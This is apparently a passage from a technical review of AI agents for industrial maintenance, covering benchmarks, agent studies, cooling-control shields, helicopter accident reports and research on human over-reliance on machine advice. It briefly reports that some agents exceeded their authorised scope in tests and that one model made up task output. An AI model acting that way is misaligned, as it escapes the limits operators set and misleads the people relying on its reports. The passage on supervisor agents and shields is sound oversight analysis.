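The score for retrieving the right data fell from 77% to 51%. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru attribute the drop entirely to tasks that require a forecast, which score zero because a database query can't run a forecasting model. They count 35 such tasks. Even if all 35 scored zero, the other 104 would average only 68%, so forecasting tasks are unlikely to explain the whole drop. The pass/fail program, by contrast, passed 21 of the 23 time-series tasks when GPT-4o wrote the queries, so the two scorers evidently use different criteria.

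The researchers also improved the prompt on the same tasks that they used for the final score. The agent passed 55% of the tasks with the first version, 78% with the second and 83% with the third. The first version described the database with the wrong property names, and the agent passed only 30% of the failure-mode tasks. After the correction, it passed 93%. This was sensible debugging, but some of the gain may not carry over to new questions. With the first version, the agent also scored below the one that worked from documents, so the graph alone was not enough to improve results.

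The 99% figure comes from software that uses no language model. The software matches the wording of a question to a pattern and runs a handler, a short program written for that kind of question. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru wrote the handlers for these families of tasks, and acknowledge that this amounts to having written the answers. Of the 139 answers, 53 came from handlers that supplied built-in knowledge without querying the graph. The figure therefore doesn't show how the software would handle an unfamiliar question.

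Handlers may still be the best choice for familiar questions. They answered in an average of 63 milliseconds, compared with 6 to 11 seconds when a model wrote the query, and they give the same answer every time. A maintenance team that asks the same ten questions about its pumps every week could use a handler for each one and a language model for any new questions.

When the graph lacks the knowledge to answer a question, the system uses a language model to add the missing information to the graph. For ten types of equipment that were absent from the graph, the model added 106 failure modes, and a language-model judge then passed 72 of 88 answers, or 82%. Each added item is tagged as model-generated. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru leave checking the items against an authority, such as the relevant ISO standard, for future work. At the plant, the program that applies failure-mode rules would have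 to read these tags, or it would treat a model's guess about how seals fail the same as an engineer's FMEA entry.

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru also develop Samyama, the graph database in the study, so they have an interest in the result. They did not test an ordinary relational database with the same descriptions and examples, and they acknowledge that doing so would help isolate the effect of the graph. Some tasks, such as counting a chiller's events, do not need a graph. The study gives fairly good reason to use a database for counting, but little reason to prefer a graph database.

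### From 118 rules to 6,690 questions

In many plants, a rule detects the problem and a technician must then decide what to do about it. De Silva and colleagues test this second step with DiagnosticIQ, a set of 6,690 multiple-choice questions made from their 118 expert rules for 16 types of equipment.

The earlier two-hour rule for the pump's vibration and bearing temperature shows how the conversion works. Writing R for running, V for high vibration and H for high temperature, the condition is

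R and (V or H) = (R and V) or (R and H).

Each bracket on the right describes a condition that is enough on its own to trigger the rule, so the program generates separate questions for high vibration and high temperature. It uses one of the rule's actions as the correct answer and takes the wrong answers from rules about dissimilar conditions. About 77% of the questions ask for the most relevant action, and the rest ask which action does not belong.

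The wrong answers come from other rules, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can choose among the actions within a rule. If the pump rule lists "inspect the bearing" and "check the alignment", each is the correct answer to its own question, but a technician with one free hour has to decide which to do first.

De Silva and colleagues tested 29 language models. The three best were released in 2026, so these results are more recent than those for AssetOpsBench. Newer models have appeared since.

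| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard questions | 73.6% | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| Ten answer options | 59.8% | 59.2% | 57.7% |
| Ten options, correct both before and after a change of wording or order | 48.0% | 44.9% | 51.5% |

The first two rows are averages that give each type of equipment equal weight. Claude Opus 4.6 scored over 85% on boilers and backup power supplies, but below 35% on pumps and cooling towers when there were ten options, so the average would be of little use to a plant with cooling-water pumps.

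The ranking of the three leaders means nothing, because the 6,690 questions contain far less information than their number suggests. The 5,180 questions that ask for the most relevant action come from 118 rules, or about 44 per rule, and a model that gets one question right tends to get the others from that rule right too. De Silva and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.9 within rules. For m questions per rule and a correlation of ρ, the sample shrinks by a factor of

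1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 43 × 0.9 ≈ 40.

The questions provide about as much information as 130 independent ones. A leading model's score has a margin of error of about four points, while the top three models are less than one point apart.

Nine practitioners who took a sample of the questions averaged 45%. De Silva and colleagues conclude that the benchmark requires specialist knowledge beyond operating experience. That is plausible, but the practitioners could also have scored low because some of the official answers are debatable.

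### Reversing the conditions

A model can choose the right action by evaluating the rule's condition or by recognising the kind of rule. To distinguish these cases, De Silva and colleagues reversed the comparisons in the questions, so that "above" became "below", and added the option "None of the above". In the pump example, vibration that has been below the limit for two hours is no reason to inspect the bearing, so a model that evaluates the condition should choose "None of the above".

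Claude Opus 4.6 still gave the original answer in 63% of cases. Five of the eight models tested did so at least 48% of the time, and none chose "None of the above" more than 24% of the time. De Silva and colleagues conclude that the models recognise rules as templates more than they evaluate them as conditions.

Reversing a condition doesn't always make the original action wrong. A stuck valve can make a room too cold or too hot, so "check the valve" may suit both. The researchers checked the altered questions by hand, which should have removed many such cases. Models may also tend to avoid "None of the above" whatever the question. But 63% is high enough that some template recognition seems very likely.

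Rewriting the rules' conditions as ordinary prose lowered the scores of 17 models by 4.2 points on average. For Claude Opus 4.6, each additional arithmetic or comparison operation in a condition cut the odds of a correct answer by 47%, which would reduce a 75% chance to about 61%. Conditions with more clauses were easier, perhaps because a longer rule is easier to recognise.

Shared wording between questions and answers explains only a little of the leading models' success. A simple program that picks the option worded most like the question scored 53% on the standard questions. With ten options it scored 39%, higher than about half of the language models. But when the researchers replaced the words that pointed to a single option, the four leading models lost only about two points.

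Training can help smaller models. De Silva and colleagues trained a Llama model with about 8 billion parameters on questions about air handlers, rewarding it for correct answers. Its score on questions about all other equipment rose from 45% to 62%, so at least some of what it learned applied beyond air handlers.

A plant can avoid much of this weakness by using ordinary software to evaluate the conditions. Such software can reliably test whether 7.1 is above 7 and whether two hours have passed. The language model then receives only the result and suggests what to inspect.

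### An agent that writes its own analysis

Fixed tools cover only the questions their developers expected. Zhou and Patel let their work-order agent write and run its own Python code. At each step, the agent writes its reasoning and code, runs the code and reads the result. The code can call prepared functions, such as one that retrieves work orders, and combine their results in ways nobody programmed in advance.

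The researchers tested the agent on 36 chiller tasks, such as summarising events, predicting work orders and grouping jobs that a crew could do together. A second language model reviewed each run. When a run passed, the researchers also checked that the agent had called the right functions with the right inputs. This check catches answers that the reviewing model wrongly passed, and it would also make AssetOpsBench's scores more reliable.

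The agent completed 72% of the tasks in a single round with a small Granite model and 56% with Mistral Large. Many of the failures were programming errors, such as unfinished text strings, undefined variables and badly formatted output that the agent kept trying to repair in a loop. With up to five rounds and feedback, Granite completed 29 of the 36 tasks, but only 20 when it had to write code without first writing down its reasoning.

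Code that runs but gives the wrong result is more dangerous than code that crashes, because the error is harder to notice. In one of Granite's failures, the code filtered the alerts incorrectly and so failed to identify them. At the plant, an empty list of alerts for the duty pump would wrongly suggest that the pump had no problems.

Zhou and Patel also removed the prepared analysis functions, leaving only the two that retrieve work orders and events, so the model had to write its own analysis code. Mistral Large could still filter and summarise work orders, but it made up the output of the grouping task. It succeeded in all five trials when given detailed instructions on how to form the groups. It couldn't predict future work orders even with a description of the statistical method to use. Generated code was adequate for simple retrieval, but the harder analysis needed either a prepared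 function or instructions that were nearly as detailed.

In the run records of AssetOpsBench, Patel and colleagues also found that calls to fixed tools (prepared functions) ran successfully more often than generated code. The comparison isn't quite fair, because only the work-order specialist writes code and its tasks may be harder. Fixed tools fail too, mostly when the agent passes them invalid or invented inputs.

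A small Granite model completed 2 of 36 work-order tasks in AssetOpsBench, while one from the same family completed about 26 of 36 in the study by Zhou and Patel. The two studies used different model versions, surrounding software and scoring, and possibly different tasks. A plant can therefore learn very little from either number if a supplier quotes it without describing the set-up.

Predefined functions can encode an engineer's knowledge of how to search a database. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent for process plants that uses such functions to retrieve sensor signals, analysts' notes and work orders. To find which sensor positions have had the most faults, the agent can retrieve the number of faults at each position instead of reading every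 note in the database.

An engineer can test such a function once, give it a version number and enter that number in the decision record. Generated code is new each time, so the record has to contain the code itself. The program that runs the code should have read-only access to the data, because a mistake in an analysis of old work orders could otherwise close some of them.

### From a correct answer to a safe action

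A DiagnosticIQ question states the condition as a fact and tests whether a model can match an action to the rule that fired. At a plant, the vibration reading may come from a loose sensor, and the correct answer, "replace the seal", may be forbidden that day because the standby pump is in the workshop. The chiller task with no valid forecast is closer to plant work because the agent must work out for itself that it should decline.

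Benchmarks also usually give every error the same weight. Suppose two agents each make the right decision about a worn pump bearing in 90 of 100 cases. One orders ten repairs one week too early, which wastes $400 each, or $4,000 in total. The other leaves ten pumps running until they fail, which costs an extra $52,000 each, or $520,000 in total. The two agents would rank equally on accuracy. When De Silva and colleagues added up the savings that experts estimated for each rule a model answered correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first, although Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest accuracy.

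A maintenance agent also has to be right repeatedly. Patel and colleagues argue that industrial agents should succeed in every one of several trials, because a plant can't keep retrying until it gets a good answer, but by default they report results for single trials. An agent that makes the right decision in 95% of weekly reviews has a 7% chance (0.95^52) of going a year without a mistake, if its errors are independent.

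Löwenmark and colleagues acknowledge that their agent bases its maintenance advice on similar past cases and cannot reliably predict how a fault will develop. Knowing this makes some of its mistakes easier to predict. Its advice may be good for a familiar bearing defect but poor after the plant changes the load on the pump, because the old cases no longer apply.

To test whether an agent acts safely, a benchmark would have to let it act in a copy of the CMMS and a simulated control system. The testers could let an approval expire or leave out a permit, then count how often the agent attempts something forbidden. They should also count needless refusals, because otherwise an agent that never acts would get a perfect score.

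Even if an agent attempted nothing forbidden in 141 such tests, its true rate of forbidden attempts could still be as high as 2.1%, with 95% confidence. With weekly reviews, that would be about one attempt a year, so the plant would still need a shield to block it.

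## Reports from systems in use and from accidents

A maintenance agent in use has to work with whatever records the plant keeps, and nobody supplies the correct answers. *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes IBM's Condition Insight Agent, which runs inside a computerised maintenance management system (CMMS), summarises a machine's condition and recommends work. Several of the agent's developers also worked on AssetOpsBench.

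### From old records to a condition category

Ordinary software first condenses each machine's records into a fixed summary. For a reading such as bearing temperature, it calculates the mean and standard deviation and flags values too many standard deviations from the mean. For a counter such as running hours, it checks the increase since the last reading. A decrease means someone reset the counter, and an unusually large or small increase is an anomaly.

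The test against the mean would miss the pump whose vibration climbed from 2 to 6 millimetres per second. In a steady climb, the last reading is never more than about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, and a common alarm limit is 3 standard deviations. The trend detection that O'Donncha and colleagues also list is therefore needed to catch this kind of fault.

Next, the software links old work orders to the failure mechanisms in the FMEA. It converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings are close together, and looks for the set of links T that minimises

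Σ C_ij T_ij − εH(T) + ρ₁KL(T1, w) + ρ₂KL(Tᵀ1, m).

Here T_ij is the strength of the link between work order i and mechanism j, and C_ij is the squared distance between their texts. The entropy term, H(T), lets one work order count partly towards several mechanisms. The last two terms penalise leaving work orders or mechanisms unmatched but don't forbid it, so an order to repaint the pump need not count as evidence of any failure. The procedure gives the same result every time, which makes it auditable, but it will also repeat any mistake, such as matching "pump noisy again" to the wrong mechanism.

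A language model then reads the summary and is instructed to use no other evidence. It writes findings and recommendations and puts the machine in a category such as "Normal", "Needs Attention" or "Not Enough Data". A separate program also assigns a category, using explicit rules about delayed work orders, emergency repairs, alerts and abnormal meter readings. When the two categories differ, the developers look for a reasoning error and refine the prompt. The system only gives advice and does not trigger maintenance work.

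### Agreement with a rule

O'Donncha and colleagues compared a general prompt for a summary of the machine's condition with a constrained prompt that also included the criteria for each category and limited the explanations to known failure mechanisms. They used the language model GPT-OSS to write the assessments and Claude 4 Sonnet to judge whether the evidence supported each statement.

| Prompt | Evidence | Agreement with the rules | Unsupported statements | Findings per machine |
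|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Work orders and machine profile | 0.68 | 0.7% | 4.9 |
| General | Everything | 0.70 | 0.3% | 4.9 |
| Constrained | Work orders and machine profile | 0.89 | 0.2% | 3.2 |
| Constrained | Everything | 0.89 or 0.91 | 0.2% or 0.8% | 3.3 |

The last row has two values in some columns because the paper's text and its results table disagree. The difference in agreement is trivial, but the difference in unsupported statements matters. When the model had all the evidence, the constrained prompt slightly reduced unsupported statements according to the table, but more than doubled them, from 0.3% to 0.8%, according to the text.

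The true share of doubtful statements is probably higher than either figure, because the judge scored each statement from 1 to 3 and only a 1 counted as unsupported. Statements that were partly supported but went beyond the data received a 2.

The general prompt did not include the plant's criteria, which makes the rise in agreement from about 0.7 to 0.9 less impressive. An engineer who had never seen the criteria would also disagree with them fairly often. Even with the constrained prompt, the model departed from the rules for about one machine in ten. A plant that wants categories that follow its rules can take them from the rule program. The language model is then useful mainly for the explanation and the recommendations, which the category check doesn't test.

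A model can also agree with the rules without being accurate. Suppose the rules label every pump with a delayed work order "Needs Attention" and every pump without alerts "Normal". They would label a sound pump "Needs Attention" if its painting was overdue, and a pump with a bearing defect that no sensor measures "Normal". A model that gave the same two labels would score 100% for agreement with the rules, although both labels would be wrong.

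O'Donncha and colleagues do not report how many machines in each category later failed, so their results don't show how accurate the categories are. If, for example, 2% of the "Normal" machines and 3% of the "Needs Attention" machines failed in the following year, the categories would hardly help a planner.

### What happened at 14 sites

The researchers applied the system to about 1,500 machines and other assets of 16 types at 14 sites. A "substantial portion" ended up under "Not Enough Data", though the paper doesn't give the number. This category is a good feature because, like the "unknown" answers in the decision table, it keeps the software from treating missing evidence as evidence of health. But the plant still has to decide what to do with these machines, because an old pump without sensors may be the one most likely to fail. A reasonable default would be to inspect them by a fixed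 date.

In the table, adding evidence barely changed the number of findings per machine, while changing the prompt cut it by about a third. O'Donncha and colleagues also cite this number as a sign that the system is cautious when evidence is sparse, but these results give little support for that.

Practitioners sometimes overrode the system, mainly because they had local knowledge or knew about planned changes. These overrides show why a person still has to review the system's advice, but without a count of them we can't tell how often the advice was wrong.

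The clearest benefit may be the time saved. Practitioners estimated that gathering one machine's records from several systems takes 20 to 30 minutes, while the agent produces its summary in 15 to 30 seconds. At 25 minutes each, 1,500 machines would take 625 hours. If a planner spent five minutes checking each of the agent's summaries, the checking would take 125 hours. The saving is plausible, but the estimate is based on conversations about the old process rather than on timing the same people with and without the agent.

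### A controller that acts on equipment

Google and DeepMind have gone further and let a learned system control equipment directly, though it operates data centre cooling rather than doing maintenance. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, Gamble and Gao (2018) explain that an earlier version only made recommendations. Operators found these took too much effort to carry out and asked for similar savings without the manual work.

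Their complaint makes sense because the system makes a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day. At the $30 per approval assumed earlier for the pump, approving every decision would cost $8,640 a day.

Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud predict how possible actions would affect energy use. The system discards actions it has low confidence in and checks the rest against safety limits set by the operators. It sends the best remaining action to the data centre, where the local control system checks it against its own limits. Operators can turn off AI control at any time, and the ordinary rules then take over smoothly. AI control also turns off automatically if the system violates a safety limit.

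The second check is a shield in the sense used earlier. It has to be local because the cloud system could lose its connection or work from outdated readings.

Gamble and Gao report that energy use per unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level when autonomous control began, and about 30% below it nine months later. This is the companies' own comparison with past performance, so changes in weather, computing load or equipment may explain part of the improvement. The companies also deliberately limited the system to a narrow operating range, which reduced the savings.

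### Better measurements in two buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes later trials with a fairer comparison. The same companies worked with Trane, a supplier of building controls, at a university and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The learned controller and Trane's ordinary one alternated daily for three months. The researchers excluded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads.

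The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Trane had tuned its ordinary controller before the trials, so the savings might be larger in a typical building. But the trials took place between seasons, and the controller saved less in hot weather and under heavy load. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) rightly treats the trials as two field experiments, not proof of a lasting, broad rollout.

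The controller had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on their results. It could guarantee the first kind, such as a minimum temperature setting, by discarding any action outside the range. The second kind, such as a maximum water temperature over the next 15 minutes, depended on a prediction. Ten neural networks each made one, and the controller kept an action only if

μ + σ ≤ u,

where μ is the average prediction, σ is the standard deviation among the ten, and u is the limit. With a limit of 45 °F, it would accept an action with an average prediction of 44.2 °F and a standard deviation of 0.5, but reject one with the same average and a standard deviation of 1. This makes the controller more careful when the networks disagree. It doesn't help when all ten make the same mistake.

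The researchers kept hand-written rules for choosing the number of chillers to run and left the other settings to the learned model. A chiller must not start and stop more than once in two hours, so turning one off requires a forecast of the cooling load over that whole period, and the model predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

The building returned to ordinary control automatically if no allowed action remained or if the learned controller broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount. Only an operator could turn the learned controller back on. The same arrangement would suit a maintenance agent, because an agent that can resume control on its own after a fault may repeat the fault before anyone has investigated it.

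### What the trials revealed about rules and data

Getting the limits right took much of the work. Building managers could easily recognise an unacceptable situation, but they had never had to list every limit in advance. Some of the limits they wrote contradicted each other and left the controller with no allowed action. Others forbade actions that the ordinary controller was already taking. Luo and colleagues found these by comparing the two controllers' decisions, then worked with Trane to relax them. Before deploying a maintenance agent, a plant could similarly check which of its planners' past decisions the new rules would have blocked.

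The ordinary controller had rarely varied its settings, so a model trained on its records learned to predict energy use without using the settings. Its predictions were accurate on those records but useless for choosing an action. The researchers discovered this by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. They solved it partly by training only on data from the learned controller, which deliberately tried a promising alternative in 5% of its decisions.

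A maintenance model could easily have the same fault, because a plant's records don't show what would have happened without its repairs. Changing one input would expose the fault, but the remedy is harder to copy, because a slightly wrong water temperature wastes a little energy for five minutes, while a bearing left in service as an experiment may fail.

The controller also learned to work around sensor errors. In one case, the chillers' sensors read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main water pipe, so the controller set the chillers to 47 °F so that the pipe sensor would read 45 °F, the limit. This is a good solution if the chillers' sensors are wrong, but if the pipe sensor were reading too low, the water would be too warm while the records showed full compliance.

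None of these savings transfers to maintenance. The cooling system produces about 300 examples a day, more than five years of weekly reviews would produce for the duty pump. Its operators can measure energy use and reverse most settings within minutes. A repair takes longer to carry out, and its benefit may take months to appear. A plant can still borrow the system's structure, with limits that people set, a second check close to the equipment and an ordinary way of working to return to.

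### What vendors automate

TechTarget, a trade publication, describes current industrial agents as coordinating maintenance work more than running machines. They may identify what needs attention, check whether a part is in stock, suggest a technician or route a work order. People and conventional control systems still make the decisions that directly affect equipment. TechTarget reports that few companies use such agents in production.

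The line between automatic and approved actions is less clear than this description suggests, because coordination includes both checking stock, which changes nothing, and assigning a technician, which commits labour. TechTarget advises buyers to ask what an agent can do without approval and what happens if its data are out of date. The answers should name specific actions, because "a human stays in the loop" could mean that a planner approves each order or only receives a monthly report.

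IFS, which sells maintenance and business software, bought the agent developer TheLoops in 2025. The two companies call their agents "digital co-workers", a term TechTarget describes as vendor hype but useful shorthand. TheLoops also describes a supervisor agent that checks whether other agents follow their rules, but this is a vendor's claim, not a measured result. If the CMMS wrongly lists a standby pump as ready, a supervisor that reads the same entry as the agent it checks would also accept the pump. A supervisor agent therefore can't replace limits on what the agents' accounts can do.

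Such limits matter more because some AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic exceeded their authorised scope during tests, as both companies disclosed in 2026.

### Why companies hold back

Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Agentic AI in Industry*, interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about what keeps agents out of production. Four barriers recurred:

- giving the agent the right context;
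- poor performance on a company's proprietary material;
- outputs that vary from run to run, which makes the agent hard to qualify for use;
- confidentiality of the data.

The researchers conclude that companies lack a way to verify what agents can do. The interviews were about software engineering, so they are only indirect evidence about maintenance, but each barrier has a counterpart at the plant. An agent may not have been told that the standby is in the workshop or what the plant's private fault codes mean. It may recommend an inspection in one run and a repair in the next. The plant's managers may also not want to send its failure records to an outside supplier.

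Verifying an agent's work is probably harder in maintenance than in programming. A programmer can test an agent's code within minutes, but no quick test can show whether a bearing would have lasted another month. TechTarget cites a 2026 qualitative study with very similar findings to support its view of industrial agents. It may be the same study, so the two shouldn't be counted as independent evidence.

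### G-REDL: a particle on the detector

Two helicopter accidents show how a monitored machine can fail without anyone stopping it in time. Neither involved a learned maintenance agent, but the official investigations covered the sensors, records and decisions in far more detail than any report on such an agent.

On 1 April 2009, the main rotor of a Super Puma helicopter separated in flight off Scotland, and all 16 people on board died. The UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma, G-REDL* (2011) traces the accident to a fatigue crack in one of eight planet gears, which circle a central gear inside the main gearbox.

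The gearbox had magnetic chip detectors, which catch metal particles from worn parts. A health and usage monitoring system (HUMS) recorded vibration and the detectors' signals.

| Time | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | HUMS recorded 667 chip warnings | Nobody investigated, because the ground station raised no alert |
| 25 March | HUMS recorded another 170 warnings over two operations; engineers found a metal particle on the detector | The engineers mistook the metal for silver or cadmium plating |
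| 25 March | The engineers described the problem to the manufacturer in conversation and by email | The manufacturer misunderstood where the particle came from and which checks the engineers had done |
| 1 April, three minutes before the first cockpit warning | HUMS began to record four more chip warnings | This helicopter type did not alert its crew to them |
| 1 April | The gearbox lost oil pressure | The rotor separated about 20 seconds later |

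Some of the 667 warnings repeated the same evidence. On 25 March, the first warning in each operation came during engine start, which suggests that a particle was already on the detector. The AAIB considers the particle the only sign of the coming failure. But one correct warning would have been enough to start an investigation if it had reached an engineer.

The AAIB also found that the ground station does not display alerts if someone closes the data card incorrectly. An agent that read only the ground station's summary would therefore have found no alerts and could have classified the gearbox as "Normal". A sensible rule would treat an incomplete download as missing data and block the "Normal" classification until someone repeated the download.

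The manufacturer mistakenly believed that the particles came from a different detector and that the engineers had already completed a maintenance task. As a result, no one carried out one step of that task, which was to open the planet-gear module and examine a ring of magnets inside. The ring also made detection harder by trapping debris before it could reach other detectors. According to IMechE, the British mechanical engineers' institution, the operator had begun planning to replace the gearbox after finding the particle. The helicopter flew for another 36 hours before the accident.

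A form with compulsory fields for the detector's location and the completed checks might have solved these problems, but a better failure model would not have. The form would also have given any software recorded facts to check, whereas a language model summarising the emails could have produced a clearer account that repeated the misunderstanding.

### LN-OJF: almost nothing to detect

On 29 April 2016, a newer Super Puma, LN-OJF, lost its main rotor near Bergen in Norway, and all 13 people on board died. The Norwegian investigators again found a fatigue fracture in a planet gear. This time no one had misread a warning, according to AIBN's *Report on the air accident near Turøy, Øygarden municipality, Hordaland county, Norway* (2018). LN-OJF had a chip detector in the gearbox's conical housing, connected to the cockpit, but the crew received no warning before the rotor separated.

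The detectors were good at finding ordinary spalling, in which a bearing surface flakes and sheds many particles. In LN-OJF, the crack started at a tiny pit in the surface and then grew beneath it, so it released few particles. Nobody had anticipated or assessed this failure mode.

After the 2009 accident, the manufacturer had started a test of how planet gears fail. The test found that the detection system caught 12% of the particles. The manufacturer considered this sufficient for ordinary spalling, but AIBN considered it inadequate for a critical part. Both views are understandable. If each particle has a 12% chance of reaching a detector, the chance of catching at least one of n particles is

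1 − 0.88^n.

With 36 particles, the chance of detection is 99%, but with five it is 47%. A detector can therefore be reliable for one failure mode and unreliable for another. A single figure for how well an agent detects "gearbox failure" would not show this difference.

The test rig also lacked the helicopter's standard oil cooler. Investigators later found particles inside LN-OJF's cooler, which traps the largest ones before they reach the oil filter. The test couldn't have revealed this, just as a simulator can't produce a failure that its developers left out.

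### What the first accident could have taught

The crack in G-REDL's gear started in the part that was missing, so the AAIB could not establish how it began. The AAIB mentioned that a crack might grow below the surface without shedding particles. The manufacturer and EASA, the European aviation regulator, still relied mainly on better particle detection. They removed the ring of magnets and improved inspections because experience suggested that a failing gear would shed plenty of metal.

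AIBN concludes that more could have been done about the possibility of a crack that produces little debris. EASA replies in *EC225 helicopter accident in Norway* that its actions should be judged by what it knew at the time. That is a fair defence against blame, but the lesson for a plant is still that it should not close a failure investigation on the most familiar explanation when part of the evidence is missing.

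Some of that evidence was available in gears that crews had already removed. Few planet gears reached their intended service life before being rejected, and the manufacturer did not routinely examine the rejected ones. In 2011 the AAIB recommended a review of this practice, and in 2018 the AIBN made a similar recommendation. When the manufacturer examined nearly 500 used planet gears, it found dents and tiny pits on almost all of those from the same stage of the gearbox. Very few such gears break, so this damage alone is a poor warning of failure.

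Both broken gears had bearings from the same supplier, one of two whose designs were interchangeable. Independent calculations put the contact stress in the outer ring 28% higher for this supplier's bearings than for the other's. A model that treated the two designs as the same part would have averaged their risks. A maintenance agent can distinguish them only if the CMMS records who made each bearing, and many parts lists probably omit this.

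LN-OJF's gearbox fell off a truck in 2015, and the manufacturer inspected, repaired and released it. AIBN found no physical evidence that the fall caused the crack, but it criticised the decision to release the gearbox because nobody could establish what loads the fall had put on the gears. The report states the engineering rule that a critical part should not return to service if nobody can determine the loads on it. An agent can apply this rule without making a prediction, but it needs a record of the fall. The release certificate and the log cards did not contain enough information to verify the repair history.

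### When monitoring is the wrong safeguard

More sensors and a better model may not be enough to prevent accidents like these. AIBN recommends research into detection but doubts that anyone can design a warning system that is effective enough and gives enough time. It therefore recommends gearboxes in which no failure of an internal component leads to a catastrophe.

The same reasoning applies to maintenance credit. A long record of correct warnings about ordinary spalling would not have been evidence that the system could detect the crack in LN-OJF. No such record exists for a failure mode that nobody has foreseen.

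The plant can therefore rely on monitoring for the bearing only because other safeguards limit the harm when monitoring fails. If the agent misses a defect, the standby pump should maintain cooling and the temperature trip should stop the duty pump before a fire starts. Both safeguards have to work without any warning from the agent, so the plant should not cut the budget for testing them to fund a better failure model.

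## Studies of how people use and override machine advice

Besides the standby pump and the temperature trip, the plant has a planner who approves the agent's proposals, but she is a safeguard only if she can tell wrong proposals from right ones. The earlier calculation of when approval is worthwhile assumed that a reviewer catches half of the wrong proposals, and left out the correct ones she rejects. Experiments can measure how often reviewers accept wrong proposals and reject correct ones.

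### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Researchers can measure over-reliance as the share of wrong advice that people follow, and under-reliance as the share of correct advice that they reject. They cannot calculate either from the approval rate alone. If the agent is right in 90% of cases, a planner who approves 90% of its proposals may have rejected every wrong proposal and no correct ones, or she may have rejected one in ten at random.

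In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) measured both errors among factory workers at Siemens and radiologists in the United States. The 48 Siemens workers each looked at 200 pictures of electronic products and had to reject those with missing, wrong or faulty components. They all saw a picture of a sound product for comparison and an AI score from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap marking where the AI located the possible defect. The 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, with either the AI score alone or the score and a heatmap.

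| Group | Wrong advice followed | Correct advice rejected | Balanced accuracy | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens workers, score only | 13.6% | 6.5% | 88.6% | 95.6% |
| Siemens workers, score and heatmap | 3.1% | 1.4% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Radiologists, score only | 42.3% | 27.6% | 79.1% | 82.2% |
| Radiologists, score and heatmap | 49.2% | 17.9% | 83.8% | 82.2% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of defective items that people reject and the share of sound items that they pass. At Siemens, the heatmap cut both kinds of error by more than three-quarters, and the workers still took about five seconds per picture. The heatmap made the radiologists follow the AI more often, whether the AI was right or wrong. Their accuracy improved because the AI was usually right, but they became no better at noticing its mistakes.

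The Siemens test used real workers and a copy of their real task, but that task resembles only part of maintenance. A worker who sees a heatmap over a missing component can check that spot by eye, but a planner can't see inside the pump's bearing, so she has no comparable way to check an explanation that vibration raised the risk estimate. The result probably transfers best to visual work, such as judging a thermal image of a motor.

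Like the benchmark scores, balanced accuracy gives equal weight to missed problems and false alarms. Radiologists who saw only the score did worse than the AI alone on this measure, but they found 90% of the lesions, while the AI found 71%. Judging by the published figures, they also raised false alarms on about 32% of the clear X-rays, compared with 7% for the AI. For the pump, it may be worth accepting more false alarms to miss fewer faults.

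The approval formula can include under-reliance. As before, q is the probability that a proposal is wrong, r the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer catches, L the loss from carrying out a wrong one and w the cost of asking. Let u be the share of correct proposals that she rejects and B the loss from rejecting one. Approval is then worthwhile when

q·r·L > w + (1 − q)·u·B.

For the switch to the standby pump, q was 10%, L was $4,000 and w was $30. Suppose rejecting a correct switch costs $2,000. A reviewer with the Siemens workers' error rates would save the plant about $200 per proposal without a heatmap and $330 with one. A reviewer with the radiologists' rates would cost the plant about $300 or $150 per proposal. These rates come from other tasks, so they don't predict how well a planner would do, but they show that approval can make decisions worse even when the reviewer catches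 half of the agent's mistakes.

### When most alerts are false

A reviewer's job is harder if faults are rare. Suppose that in 1,000 pump-weeks a fault is developing in 10. A model that detects 90% of faults and gives a false alarm in 5% of the other 990 pump-weeks produces 9 true alerts and, on average, 49.5 false ones. The share of alerts that are real is

9/(9 + 49.5) ≈ 15%.

A model that caught all ten faults would raise the share only to 17%, while one that cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 48%.

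Alerts that are mostly false can still be worth acting on if the action is cheap. At $100 per inspection, following up all 58.5 alerts costs $5,850, or $650 for each fault found. If a planner screens the alerts first and dismisses 80% of the false ones and 20% of the real ones, she saves about 40 inspections, worth $4,000, but misses 1.8 faults. If those pumps fail, the extra cost is about $94,000. Screening makes more sense when each alert would otherwise lead to an $8,000 repair, because the 40 false alerts she dismisses could have cost the plant up to $317,000.

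People also tend to respond less, or more slowly, to an alarm that is usually false, which human-factors researchers call the cry-wolf effect. This effect is one reason the process industries have guidance on alarm rates. The best-known documents are EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of equipment users, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation. Both treat an average of about one alarm every ten minutes as very likely manageable for one operator.

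That benchmark covers the number of alarms, regardless of how many are real. With weekly reviews of 200 pumps, the model above would raise about 12 alerts a week, 85% of them false. The plant would still easily meet the benchmark, which allows about 1,000 a week. If the same model checked every pump every ten minutes and still gave false alarms in 5% of checks, the operator would receive ten false alarms every ten minutes. ISA-18.2 also reserves the word "alarm" for conditions that need a timely response from the operator, so a warning that a bearing may fail in three weeks belongs on the planner's list, not on the control-room alarm screen.

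### Truck technicians and breakdown alerts

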